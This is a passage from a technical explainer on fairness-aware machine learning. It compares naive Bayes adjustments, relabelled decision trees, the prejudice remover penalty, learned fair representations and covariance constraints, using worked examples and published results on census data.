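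Separate cut-offs of 80% for men and 40% for women would accept the same six people, because changing P(Y | S) multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor. This preserves the order within each group and moves only the group's cut-off. The adjusted model therefore amounts to post-processing, and it needs to know each applicant's sex.

### One model for each group

Calders and Verwer's next approach trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group and then balances the two with the same kind of loop. This lets a feature affect predictions differently for men and women. For example, part-time work may be a strong sign of low income in one group and a weak one in the other.

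Training a separate model for each group also reduces some of the error caused by the independence assumption. In census data, occupation, working hours and family relationship are correlated partly because each is related to sex. An ordinary naive Bayes model treats them as independent evidence and in effect counts sex several times. Within one group, sex is constant, which removes this source of double counting.

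The drawback of separate models is that each has less data. Among the ten applicants, all the rejected women applied for education posts and none of the accepted women did. Unless the analyst adds something to the counts, a women's model gives all three rejected women an acceptance probability of exactly zero, and increasing the women's overall acceptance rate cannot raise it. The men's model separates accepted and rejected men just as completely. The problem is much less serious in a census with thousands of women, but it can still occur for rare categories or small minorities.

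### A hidden label

The most ambitious of the three approaches assumes that each person has an unbiased label, L, which was never recorded and is unrelated to group membership. It treats the recorded label, Y, as the result of discrimination acting on L. The model estimates L from the data and predicts it instead of Y.

Suppose that six of the ten applicants deserved acceptance, the same number as were accepted in the records. Since L is unrelated to sex, three men and three women deserved it. If employers' errors only harmed women and favoured men, the two accepted women and the rejected man have the right labels. One of the three rejected women must then have deserved acceptance, and one of the four accepted men must not have.

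The model finds likely candidates by expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting models with unobserved variables. It starts with a guess at the model's probabilities and alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, it calculates for each person

P(L = + | record) ∝ P(L = +) × P(Y | L = +, S) × P(X | L = +, S)

and the corresponding figure for L = −, then scales the two to add up to one. In the maximisation step, it recounts everything using these probabilities as fractions of a person, so that a rejected woman with a 40% chance of having deserved acceptance counts as 0.4 of a positive record. It repeats both steps until the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data, stops rising. The result resembles massaging, with labels that change by degrees.

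Calders and Verwer tested all three models on artificial and real data. The hidden-variable model performed disappointingly, even though it represented discrimination most explicitly. This is probably because of how the model is fitted. No record contains L, so nothing forces it to represent merit. Instead, L takes on whatever meaning best accounts for all the features together, and a dozen features affect the likelihood far more than one recorded label does.

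The census data make this especially likely because they include both level and years of education, which are nearly the same thing, and both marital status and family relationship. A naive Bayes model wrongly treats the attributes in each pair as unrelated, so a hidden variable that separates married from unmarried people can greatly raise the likelihood even if it is a poor guide to who deserves a high income. Expectation-maximisation can also reach different solutions from different starting values.

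Later researchers paid most attention to the two-model version, but the idea of a hidden label continued in other probabilistic models. In *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018) introduce an unobserved target label that modifies the likelihood, and sum over its possible values.

### Choosing splits with two labels in mind

A decision tree learner starts with all the records and looks for the feature that best separates positive from negative labels. It divides the records by that feature, then repeats the search within each branch. Each final branch, called a leaf, predicts the majority label of its records.

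One common measure of a split is information gain. It relies on entropy, which measures how mixed a set of records is. For a set with shares p and 1 − p of the two labels,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the labels are the same and 1 when they divide evenly. The information gain of a split is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the branches, weighted by their size. *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010) computes this gain twice for every possible split, once for the label (IGC) and once with the protected attribute in place of the label (IGS). A high IGS means that the split separates men from women.

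They then combined the two gains by subtracting IGS from IGC, dividing IGC by IGS, or adding them. The table shows this calculation for the first split among the ten applicants.

| Split on | Gain on label (IGC) | Gain on sex (IGS) | IGC − IGS | IGC / IGS | IGC + IGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.256 | 0 | 0.256 | unlimited | 0.256 |
| Highest degree | 0.285 | 0.115 | 0.171 | 2.5 | 0.400 |
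| Job type | 0.695 | 0.400 | 0.295 | 1.7 | 1.095 |

An ordinary tree splits on job type, which produces the rule with a gap of 60 points. With subtraction, the tree still splits on job type, because its advantage in predicting the label outweighs the penalty. With division, the tree splits on ethnicity, which is unrelated to sex in this table. This tree accepts natives and rejects everyone else, the same rule that massaging produced, and matches eight of the ten labels.

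In *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, a chapter reviewing their group's methods, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) report that changing the splitting criterion to penalise splits that reveal sex did not by itself significantly reduce an ordinary tree's gap of 16.65 points on Census Income. They call this a "surprising failure" that needs more research.

This may be partly because the penalty applies to one split at a time, while the gap depends on the whole tree. Several splits that each reveal little about sex can reveal a lot together, as with the paired features on which the disparate-impact remover failed. The learner is also still fitting labels whose base rates differ by 19 points between men and women, and any tree that fits them well will have a gap.

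### Relabelling leaves

Adding the gains rewards splits that separate men from women, yet it gave the best results when Kamiran and colleagues also changed the predictions of some leaves after the tree was complete.

Relabelling needs leaves that consist mostly of one sex. Suppose a tree sorts 500 men and 500 women, and one leaf holds 50 of each. Of these 100 people, 48 have positive labels, so the leaf predicts the negative outcome. Relabelling it as positive loses four correct predictions and selects 50 more men and 50 more women, so the gap stays the same. Now suppose the leaf is split by sex, with 24 positive labels in each half. An ordinary tree would never make this split, since it gives no information about the label. But relabelling only the women's leaf loses two correct predictions out of 1,000 and narrows the gap by ten points. Adding the gains produces many such leaves. On its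 own this may well make the tree less fair, but it gives the relabelling step leaves it can use to narrow the gap.

For each leaf, let p and n be the numbers of positive and negative records, m and f the numbers of men and women, N the size of the dataset, and M and F the total numbers of men and women. Relabelling a leaf changes two things:

loss of accuracy = |p − n| / N

change in gap = ± (m/M − f/F)

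The sign is plus if the leaf changes from negative to positive and minus if it changes from positive to negative. The figures below are for the tree that splits the ten applicants by job type.

| Leaf | Men, women | Positive, negative | Prediction | Accuracy lost if relabelled | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 3, 1 | 4, 0 | Accept | 40 points | −40 points |
| Healthcare | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Accept | 10 points | −20 points |
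| Education | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | Reject | 30 points | −60 points |

The analyst wants to relabel the set of leaves that brings the gap down to an acceptable level with the smallest loss of accuracy. Kamiran and colleagues recognised this as a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Suppose all three leaves are relabelled, which gives a gap of −60 points and an accuracy of 10%. Restoring a leaf's original label increases both accuracy and the gap. The increase in accuracy is the leaf's value, and the increase in the gap is its weight. If the final gap may be no more than zero, the weight limit is 60 points. The board and healthcare leaves together weigh exactly 60 and restore 50 points of accuracy. The education leaf weighs 60 by itself and restores only 30, so it stays relabelled. The tree's gap is then zero and its accuracy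 60%.

As a shortcut, the 2010 algorithm ranks the leaves by how much of the gap they close per point of accuracy lost, and relabels them in that order until the gap is small enough. Here the healthcare and education leaves tie at a ratio of 2. If the algorithm relabels healthcare first, the gap is still 40 points, so it relabels education too. The gap is then −20 points and accuracy is 50%, which is worse than relabelling education alone. Such overshooting matters less when there are hundreds of small leaves.

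The 2013 chapter works through another example with ten people labelled by income. The tree's selection rates have a gap of 20 points, and the analyst wants 5 or less. One leaf contains a single person, a non-native man with a university degree. Rejecting him means one fewer of the five men is selected, which closes the gap by 20 points, though the chapter's table mistakenly gives 10. With the correct figure, relabelling that leaf is enough to meet the target, so the algorithm can stop there, as it does in the example.

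Qafari and van der Aalst (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Process Mining*, replaced the shortcut with dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from solutions to smaller versions of the problem. They round the figures first to keep the calculation manageable, so the answer is approximately optimal. They applied the method to the work logs that companies analyse to find the causes of delays. A tree built from these logs may attribute delays to the busiest employees, which is both unfair and obvious. Making busyness the protected attribute lets other causes show up. Qafari and van der Aalst point out that an analyst may want to relabel in one direction only, because calling a punctual case late means inventing a delay. The gap may then stay above the chosen limit.

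Relabelling works on any finished tree and leaves the splits alone, so the 2013 chapter classes it as post-processing, although the 2010 paper presented it as part of the learning procedure. Unlike separate cut-offs, it does not require a person's sex at the time of a decision, because the analyst needs only the numbers of men and women from the training data in each leaf. On Census Income, it reduced the gap to zero with reasonably high accuracy. The analyst can keep relabelling until the gap on a separate validation set is zero, a check that changing the training data does not provide.

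Leaf relabelling can change the number of positive predictions, whereas massaging and the naive Bayes loop both keep it constant. In the table of leaves, relabelling the education leaf means accepting all ten applicants, so an employer with six vacancies could not use the result. Relabelling also changes every prediction in a leaf together, so when a leaf that contains mostly men changes to a negative prediction, the women in it also get negative predictions.

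### Changing the model or changing the data

Kamiran and Calders compared accuracy on Census Income only among results with a selection-rate gap between 0 and 4 points. Among these, their pre-processing methods matched the adapted trees and beat the naive Bayes models. The 2013 chapter also ranked the naive Bayes models below the Eindhoven group's methods.

The comparison is limited because Kamiran and Calders designed most of the methods in it and it covers only one dataset. The ordinary decision tree was already a strong classifier on that dataset, so some of the adapted naive Bayes models' deficit may be due to naive Bayes itself rather than the fairness adjustment. Kamiran and Calders also note that where trees or naive Bayes models predict badly, the fair versions will too.

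Pre-processing works with any classifier, while the tree and naive Bayes adaptations need reworking for each new type of model. This matters less when, for example, a lender already uses a small tree because its staff can read the rules. The lender could relabel a few leaves and show exactly which rules changed.

The methods also differ in whether they need S for prediction. The adjusted naive Bayes model uses it to choose the right group rate, and the two-model version uses it to choose a model, so both break Kamiran and Calders' rule that the classifier should not use S for prediction. A relabelled tree can obey the rule if the learner never splits on S directly. But adding the gains makes the learner favour splits on stand-ins for sex, such as the census category "husband". The tree then treats men and women differently through those features, so it follows the rule's wording more closely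 than its purpose.

### What later work kept

Calders and Verwer's paper received a Test of Time Award in 2020, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020). Researchers also kept building fairness into the criteria for choosing splits, in single trees, random forests and trees that learn from data streams. Some of these criteria combine several definitions of fairness, not just similar selection rates.

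Researchers also applied leaf relabelling to random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. Changing one leaf alters only one tree's contribution, so the analyst can move borderline people across the decision threshold in much smaller steps than in a single tree. Other researchers combine relabelling with pruning, which removes branches, to keep the corrected tree readable.

*Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees* (2019) states the whole tree as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, rather than splitting first and correcting later. A solver searches over the splits and predictions together, taking both accuracy and discrimination into account. This avoids judging each split in isolation, and in the paper's tests it lost less accuracy than earlier methods, most of which relied on rules of thumb. The drawback is computing time, since the number of possible trees grows very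 quickly with their depth.

In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and no single split or leaf decides anyone's outcome. A fairness requirement therefore fits more naturally into the objective that all the trees minimise together than into individual splits or leaves.

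## Penalties in the training objective

Logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks all minimise a loss, to which an engineer can add a second number that grows as the predictions depend more on the protected attribute:

objective = prediction loss + η × dependence on S

The weight η (eta) sets how much accuracy the algorithm gives up for each reduction in dependence. At η = 0 it trains an ordinary model, and as η rises it gives up more. Toshihiro Kamishima presented a penalty of this kind, the prejudice remover, at a workshop in 2011. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) then published an improved version in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*.

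### Prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy

Kamishima and colleagues distinguish three causes of unfairness. One is "prejudice", which they define as any statistical dependence between S and the other variables. Prejudice is direct if the model uses S as an input, and indirect if the predictions are related to S for any reason, including the redlining effect. It is latent if the features reveal S but the predictions are unrelated to it, as when a CV mentions a hobby that is typical of one sex but has no bearing on the outcome.

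Underestimation occurs when a model trained on limited data disadvantages a group more than the data do. On Census Income, the gap between men and women is 19 points in the labels but 33 points in a naive Bayes model's predictions, or 27 without the sex column. Kamishima and colleagues attribute this to learning algorithms' bias toward simple patterns, which leads to the neglect of small categories such as high-earning women. This can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression trained on the same records has a gap of only 19 points. Naive Bayes also counts sex several times through related features, which probably matters more here.

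Negative legacy is unfair sampling or labelling in the records. If a bank refused minority applicants without assessing them, it has few records of how such borrowers repay, and if it wrongly rejected them, the labels on their applications are false. The data alone rarely reveal either problem, though a small set of cases with fair labels could help to correct it.

The prejudice remover acts only on indirect prejudice.

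### The prejudice index

Kamishima and colleagues measure indirect prejudice by mutual information, a quantity from information theory that expresses how much knowing one variable reveals about another:

PI = Σ P(y, s) × ln [P(y, s) / (P(y) × P(s))]

The sum covers every combination of outcome y and group s. The table shows the calculation of this prejudice index (PI) for the recorded outcomes of the ten job applicants.

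| Group and outcome | Observed share | Share if independent | Ratio | Share × ln(ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.1151 |
| Men, rejected | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.0693 |
| Women, accepted | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | −0.0811 |
| Women, rejected | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.1216 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.0863 |

The ratios are the reciprocals of the reweighing weights, so if all four weights are 1, every logarithm is zero and so is the index. With two groups and two outcomes, the index is zero exactly when the gap is zero.

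Dividing by √(H(Y) × H(S)), where H is entropy, gives a normalised index between 0 and 1. For the ten applicants it is 0.126.

The index shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. If the gap were 20 points instead of 40, with the same six acceptances overall, the index would be 0.021, about a quarter as large. The penalty therefore weakens as the gap closes, and at any finite η the algorithm will usually leave a small gap. The index also has no sign, so it does not show which group has the higher acceptance rate.

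### What the algorithm minimises

The prejudice remover uses logistic regression with separate parameters for each group. In full, the objective is

−Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, sᵢ) + η × n × PI + (λ/2) × (sum of squared parameters)

where n is the number of records. The first term is the ordinary loss of logistic regression and the last is L2 regularisation. When the paper restates this formula for logistic regression, it omits the minus sign at the start. Read literally, that version would reward bad predictions, but the general formula is correct.

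A simplified choice between two models, without the L2 term, shows how η works. The first model gives each of the ten applicants the recorded acceptance rate for their job type, which is 100% for board posts, 67% for healthcare and 0% for education. The second gives natives 83% and non-natives 25%. Its index is zero because ethnicity is unrelated to sex in this table.

| Model | Prediction loss | n × PI | Total at η = 1 | Total at η = 2 |
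|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job type | 1.91 | 1.58 | 3.49 | 5.08 |
| Ethnicity | 4.95 | 0 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The job-type model has the better objective value until η reaches about 1.9, and the ethnicity model does above that. An actual training run can also produce any model in between. The result is the same rule that massaging produced, and it harms non-natives in the same way.

To compute the index exactly, the algorithm would need the average prediction for each group over every possible combination of features, weighted by how common each is in the population. Kamishima and colleagues replace this with the average over the group's members in the training data:

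P(+ | s) ≈ average of the model's probabilities for the training records in group s

The 2011 version replaced each group's average probability with the model's probability for a person with the group's average features. Kamishima and colleagues later reported that this approximated the index badly. The two probabilities can differ because probabilities do not average in the same way as features. If half of a group has a probability of 98% and the other half 50%, the average is 74%, but a person with features halfway between the two halves would have a probability of 87.5%.

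### Results on Census Income

Kamishima and colleagues compared their method with ordinary logistic regression, naive Bayes and Calders and Verwer's two-model version of naive Bayes. They ran five-fold cross-validation on 16,281 census records, with sex as S.

| Method | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap (points) | Normalised index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 18.9 | 0.052 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 85.0% | 18.4 | 0.049 |
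| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 | 0.042 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 | 0.024 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.2% | 33.2 | 0.112 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 82.6% | 26.7 | 0.072 |
| Two naive Bayes models | 81.3% | −0.2 | 0.000004 |

The penalty reduces the gap but greatly lowers accuracy. At η = 30 the model is barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. The two naive Bayes models close the gap completely and are more accurate than the prejudice remover at η = 15. Kamishima and colleagues concede that their method removes prejudice less efficiently.

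Kamishima and colleagues argue that the method has a different advantage, which is that it learns to ignore features that depend on the sensitive attribute S. They illustrate this with 20,000 simulated people, each with a hidden quality, q. Feature A equals q, and feature B equals q + 1 in one group and q − 1 in the other. The label is positive if A + B is at least zero. Without a penalty, the model gives both features a weight of about 11. When the penalty strength η is 150, the weight on A is about 55, and the weight on B is about −53 in one group and −54 in the other.

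The weights do not support this, since B's weight is almost as large as A's but has the opposite sign. Adding up the terms, including the constant for each group, gives a score of about 2.3q − 0.6 in one group and 2.0q − 0.5 in the other. The model therefore judges hidden quality by almost the same standard in both groups, and about 40% of each group passes. This is a good outcome, but the model reaches it by using B to cancel part of A and then correcting for group membership, so it needs to know each person's group.

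Training can also fail. The objective is non-convex, so an algorithm that moves downhill may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point. In the simulation, the results became unstable when η was above 200.

### Equal probabilities, unequal decisions

The prejudice remover measures dependence using the model's probabilities, but applicants receive yes-or-no decisions. In the earlier example of two groups with 60% base rates, both groups have the same average probability, so the index is zero and the penalty has no effect, even though a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all of one group and half of the other.

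Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, identified this as a main reason why the two naive Bayes models had done better. Calders and Verwer's loop adjusts the model until the gap in its actual decisions is zero. Kamishima's group rebuilt the prejudice remover so that its index used decisions instead of probabilities. A tiny change in the parameters usually changes nobody's decision, so the new index has no useful slope, and they minimized the objective with Powell's method, a search procedure that doesn't need one.

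Both versions were tested on 15,696 records from Census Income and 60,420 from the Dutch census. The last row of the table gives results for a trained logistic regression with a separate cut-off for each group.

| Method | Census Income: gap | Accuracy | Dutch census: gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 17.2 | 86.2% | 17.1 | 81.9% |
| Prejudice remover, probabilities (η = 30) | 5.6 | 81.4% | 16.1 | 79.0% |
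| Prejudice remover, decisions (η = 10,000) | 0.8 | 82.8% | 0.1 | 71.6% |
| Two naive Bayes models | 0.0 | 82.5% | −0.3 | 75.7% |
| Logistic regression, separate cut-offs | 0.0 | 84.0% | −0.1 | 77.8% |

The original penalty hardly affected the gap in the Dutch data. It narrowed the gap on Census Income, but partly because the model selected only 5.0% of people, although 23.5% had a positive label. If two thirds of the sample were men, as in the full dataset, the model selected about 7% of men and 1% of women. Ordinary logistic regression selected about 24% and 7%. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates fell from about 0.29 to 0.18, so the penalty made the disparity worse by the four-fifths rule.

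The version based on decisions did close the gap, but on the Dutch data it accepted 63.5% of people when 47.6% had a positive label, and it lost ten points of accuracy. Separate cut-offs for each group were more accurate on both datasets. They need S at decision time, but so does the prejudice remover, which has separate parameters for each group. The penalty therefore offers no clear advantage over adjusting the cut-offs afterwards.

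η is hard to choose. A value of 30 had very different effects on the two datasets, and values above 100 made the original version put everyone into one class. AIF360 includes the prejudice remover with a default of η = 1, which may change little, since even η = 5 removed only about a quarter of the gap on Kamishima and colleagues' census records.

### Learned fair representations

The prejudice remover protects only the decision the analyst trained it for. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) instead applies penalties to a new description of each person, which other people can use for their own decisions. An impartial party, such as a regulator, would convert personal records into descriptions that don't reveal the protected attribute. A vendor, such as a lender, could then build any classifier on those descriptions. Cynthia Dwork, a co-author, had proposed this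 division of labour earlier with others, but their version required somebody to specify in advance how similar any two people are, and it could not convert the records of people who were missing from the original data.

The new description says how much a person resembles each of several prototypes, which are artificial records placed among the real ones. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the prototypes, a person with features x belongs to prototype k to the degree

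Mₖ = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

where d is a squared distance that gives each feature its own weight. For someone at distances of 1 and 2 from two prototypes, the degrees are 0.73 and 0.27. Each prototype also has a score w between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the average of the scores, weighted by the degrees. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, this person's prediction is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.71.

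The algorithm places the prototypes and sets the scores by minimising

A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

| Term | What it adds up | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, L_z | For each prototype, the difference between the two groups' average degree of membership | Descriptions that do not depend on the group |
| Reconstruction, L_x | The squared difference between each person's features and the average of the prototypes, weighted by the degrees | Keeping information about the person |
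| Prediction, L_y | The ordinary loss for predicting the label | Accurate decisions |

The parity term alone can be minimized by putting all the prototypes in the same place, which is useless because everyone then has the same description. The other two terms are meant to prevent this but do not always do so. In the benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues, the method gave all 1,000 people in German Credit a positive label.

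The method is pre-processing because it produces a new dataset that any later classifier can use. But, like in-processing methods, it minimises a loss that includes the prediction error of a built-in classifier. The prototypes may also have lost information that a vendor needs to predict something very different from the training label.

Zemel and colleagues prove that if the parity term is zero, the groups' average predictions are equal, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the degrees. This guarantee again covers only averages. Suppose the two prototypes have scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and every man belongs 50% to each. Half of the women belong 90% to the first prototype and 10% to the second, and the other half the reverse. The average degrees are the same for men and women, so the parity term is zero. But every man has a prediction of 0.55, while half the women have 0.83 and half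 have 0.27, so a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all the men and half the women. A vendor could also recover each person's sex by checking whether their degrees are equal. Giving the vendor one prototype per person, drawn at random with probabilities equal to the degrees, would prevent this but lose information.

### Tests of the representations

Zemel and colleagues tested their method on German Credit, with age as the protected attribute; on 45,222 records from Census Income, with sex; and on 147,473 patients from the Heritage Health Prize, a prediction contest. The Heritage dataset has 1,157 features, and the task was to predict whether a patient would spend any days in hospital in a given year. The protected attribute was whether the patient was over 65.

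"Learning Fair Representations" compared its method with ordinary logistic regression, naive Bayes with massaging, and the prejudice remover. Learned representations reached very low gaps between groups on all three datasets and kept fairly high accuracy. Massaging did well on Census Income but much worse on the health data. The prejudice remover limited the gap more consistently than massaging but did not match learned representations overall.

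This comparison probably put the prejudice remover at a disadvantage. Zemel and colleagues cite the 2011 version, whose approximation Kamishima and colleagues later abandoned, and tried values of η only up to 3. They tuned their own method over a wider grid, with five or six values for each of two weights.

They also measured individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. Their consistency score compares each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the data. Learned representations had the highest score on every dataset. But a model that gives everyone the same prediction gets a perfect score, so a high score means little unless accuracy is high too.

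To find out how much the descriptions revealed about the protected attribute, they trained a linear model to predict the attribute from them. Its accuracy was much closer to 0.5 than that of a model trained on the original features. On Census Income, the two groups' average membership differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype. These results are good evidence that a linear classifier can recover little about the protected attribute from the descriptions, but a more flexible one might still find a pattern like the one in the example above.

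In another experiment they removed age from the census features, learned representations for predicting income, and then used the same representations to predict age. Compared with predicting age directly from the features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between men and women shrank by more than 97%. This supports the idea that one set of representations can be used for several decisions, though the researchers tried only one extra task.

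The final version of the method gives each group its own feature weights. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities, one where good grades in economics predict success at university and one where excellence in sport does. Separate weights can reflect this difference, but the regulator then needs to know each new applicant's group to convert their record.

### A convex constraint

Like the prejudice remover, the learned-representations method has a non-convex objective, and it also requires the analyst to choose the number of prototypes. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) criticise it on both points in *Fairness Constraints*. They looked for a measure of unfairness that would keep training convex, so that the objective has a single valley and any algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the best solution.

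Their measure uses the distance between each person and the classifier's decision boundary, with a positive sign for people whom the classifier accepts. For a linear classifier with parameters θ, the distance is d(x) = θ · x, the sum of the features multiplied by their parameters. The covariance between this distance and the protected attribute, coded as z = 0 or 1, is

cov = (1/n) × Σ (zᵢ − average z) × d(xᵢ)

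The covariance between z and the distance equals p × (1 − p) × (average distance in the group with z = 1 − average distance in the other group), where p is the share of people with z = 1. Each distance is a weighted sum of the model's parameters, so the covariance is too, and requiring it to lie between −c and c leaves the problem convex. The analyst sets c, and a smaller value allows less difference between the groups but usually lowers accuracy.

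This kind of constraint is equivalent to a penalty, because for each c some penalty weight on the covariance gives the same solution. Agarwal and colleagues' repeated reweighting also enforces a constraint. Unlike the prejudice remover, Zafar and colleagues' classifier uses S only in training, so it doesn't need an applicant's sex or race to make a prediction. It can also handle several protected attributes at once, and attributes with more than two values, such as race.

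They also offer a reversed version, which minimises the covariance while keeping the loss within a chosen percentage of the lowest possible. It is meant to reflect the business-necessity defence in American law, under which an employer may need to show that a practice causes as little disparity as its legitimate needs allow. The analyst can also limit the loss for particular people, for instance so that the fair classifier rejects nobody whom the ordinary one accepted.

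Zafar and colleagues tested logistic regression and support vector machines on Census Income and on 41,188 records of a bank's marketing calls, where the positive outcome was opening a deposit account. Their method traded accuracy for fairness about as well as the prejudice remover did, slightly better on the census data and slightly worse on the bank data. Preferential sampling did worst, and its selection-rate ratio never reached 0.8. Cavus and Yardimci later applied the same technique to census data and got ratios well above that, which suggests that the results depend heavily on implementation details.

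On Census Income, the constrained classifiers accepted more women and fewer men, but on the bank data they only rejected more people in the favoured group, because this reduced accuracy less. Zafar and colleagues point out that a bank would rather find new customers than turn away likely ones.

### Stand-ins for the selection rate

Covariance depends on each group's average signed distance from the boundary, whereas the four-fifths rule depends on how many people in each group fall on either side. Suppose five men all have a distance of 1, four women have −1 and one woman has 9. Both groups average 1, so the covariance is zero, but the classifier accepts all the men and only one of the five women.

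Equal selection rates also don't guarantee a covariance near zero. If half of each group is accepted, but the accepted men have distances of 9 and the accepted women have distances of 1, the covariance can be nonzero. Zafar and colleagues state that equal rates imply a covariance close to zero in a large sample, which is true if the distances have the same distribution in both groups. On their datasets, a lower covariance did go with a higher selection-rate ratio, but they acknowledge that they observed this relationship and did not derive it. An analyst with a target ratio therefore has to find the right c by trial and error.

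Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, explain the problem in general terms. The selection rate is the average of a step function that equals 1 for people above the boundary and 0 for everyone else. Algorithms that follow slopes can't use a step, so researchers replace it with a smooth stand-in, or surrogate. Covariance corresponds to using the distance itself. The true gap is then

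true gap = gap measured by the surrogate + remainder

Training reduces only the part that the surrogate measures. In the example of the five men and five women, that part is zero and the remainder is 80 percentage points.

The damage comes from people far from the boundary, such as the woman at 9, whose distance can outweigh everyone else's. A bounded surrogate limits their influence. The sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses to turn distances into probabilities, averages 0.73 for the men and 0.42 for the women, a gap of 31 points. Multiplying all the distances by five first makes the curve steeper and widens the gap to 79 points, close to the true figure. But a steeper curve is flatter away from the boundary, so it gives the algorithm less help in deciding which way to move people who are far from it. The sigmoid is also not convex.

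The prejudice remover averages the model's probabilities, which amounts to using the ordinary sigmoid. Its difficulty with actual decisions is therefore another case of a large remainder.

Yao and colleagues propose a more general sigmoid, with a proven upper limit on how far the result can be from demographic parity, and an algorithm that re-estimates the remainder during training and corrects for it. On three real datasets, both generally made predictions fairer and less variable across runs, with accuracy similar to that of other methods. Their theory also implies better guarantees when the groups are similar in size.

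### Penalties on neural networks

A neural network's loss is non-convex even without a fairness term, so Zafar and colleagues' constraint loses its main benefit. The penalty is still easy to add, because any smooth surrogate can be included in a loss minimised by gradient descent. According to Yao and colleagues, researchers have used the covariance measure in training on partly labelled data, in meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly to new tasks), and together with privacy protections. Yao and colleagues also cite work in which constraints based on surrogates produced unfair classifiers even when the constraint was met exactly on the training data.

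Unlike fixed weights, a penalty should keep its influence once a large network fits every training label, because the network also reproduces the gap in the labels and the penalty on that gap stays above zero. But the penalty applies only to the training records, so a large network can satisfy it by changing its output for a few of those people, without learning a rule that treats new applicants equally. The analyst therefore has to choose η by measuring the gap in the network's yes-or-no decisions on records it has not seen.

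## Which definition of fairness each method targets

Demographic parity holds when the prediction is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute S. Nearly all the early methods aim for this condition, but they impose it at different stages, and what an analyst can guarantee depends on the stage. Massaging, reweighing and sampling make the recorded label independent of S. The disparate-impact remover makes the features independent of S, while the naive Bayes models, the relabelled trees and the penalties act on the prediction itself.

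### Independent features, labels and predictions

Suppose the features, taken together, are independent of S. A classifier that uses only those features accepts everyone whose features fall within some region A, so

P(prediction = + | S = s) = P(X in A | S = s) = P(X in A)

The last expression does not contain s, so both groups have the same selection rate, whatever labels the classifier learned from and however accurate it is. Conversely, if the features are not independent of S, some region of feature space contains a larger share of one group than of the other, and a classifier that accepts exactly that region selects the groups at different rates. Parity is therefore guaranteed for every classifier exactly when the features are jointly independent of S. Repairing features one at a time does not ensure joint independence, because a combination of repaired features can still reveal the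 group.

Making the label independent of S gives no such guarantee, because the labels affect a prediction only through training. For example, the two groups with 60% base rates had different selection rates. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (2017) develops a two-phase framework for building a classifier with a theoretical guarantee.

Methods that act on the prediction can measure the gap directly, but Kamishima and colleagues warn that the measured gap may differ from the gap in actual decisions. This can happen because probabilities differ from decisions, and also because of model bias. A logistic regression or naive Bayes model can represent only certain patterns, so predictions that are independent of S according to the model's own estimates may not be independent among real people. Calders and Verwer's loop avoids both problems on the training records because it counts the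 model's actual decisions.

Deleting the S column makes the prediction independent of S only among people with identical features, which leaves room for the redlining effect.

The table groups the early methods by what they make independent of S, whereas Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues' *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018) groups methods by stage.

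| Method | What it changes | What it makes independent of S | S needed for prediction? | Suitable learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | Labels of borderline records | Label | No | Any |
| Reweighing | Weights of records | Label | No | Any that accept weights |
| Uniform and preferential sampling | Number of copies of each record | Label | No | Any |
| Disparate-impact remover | Feature values | Each feature separately | Yes, to find an applicant's rank | Any, if the features are ordered |
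| Learned fair representations | Features, replaced by degrees of membership in prototypes | Average degree of membership | Yes, in the final version | Built-in classifier or any other |
| Adjusted and two-model naive Bayes | Each group's rate of positive outcomes | Decision | Yes | Naive Bayes |
| Trees with relabelled leaves | Splits and leaf predictions | Decision | No, if the tree never splits on S | Decision trees, random forests |
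| Prejudice remover | Training objective | Predicted probability, on average | Yes, since each group has its own parameters | Logistic regression and similar models |
| Covariance constraint | Training objective | Average distance from the decision boundary | No | Logistic regression, support vector machines |

### Equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires the prediction to be independent of S among people with the same label:

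P(prediction = + | favoured group, Y = y) = P(prediction = + | deprived group, Y = y)

for y = + and for y = −. With y = +, the equation says that the groups have equal true positive rates, and with y = − that they have equal false positive rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that men and women who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one.

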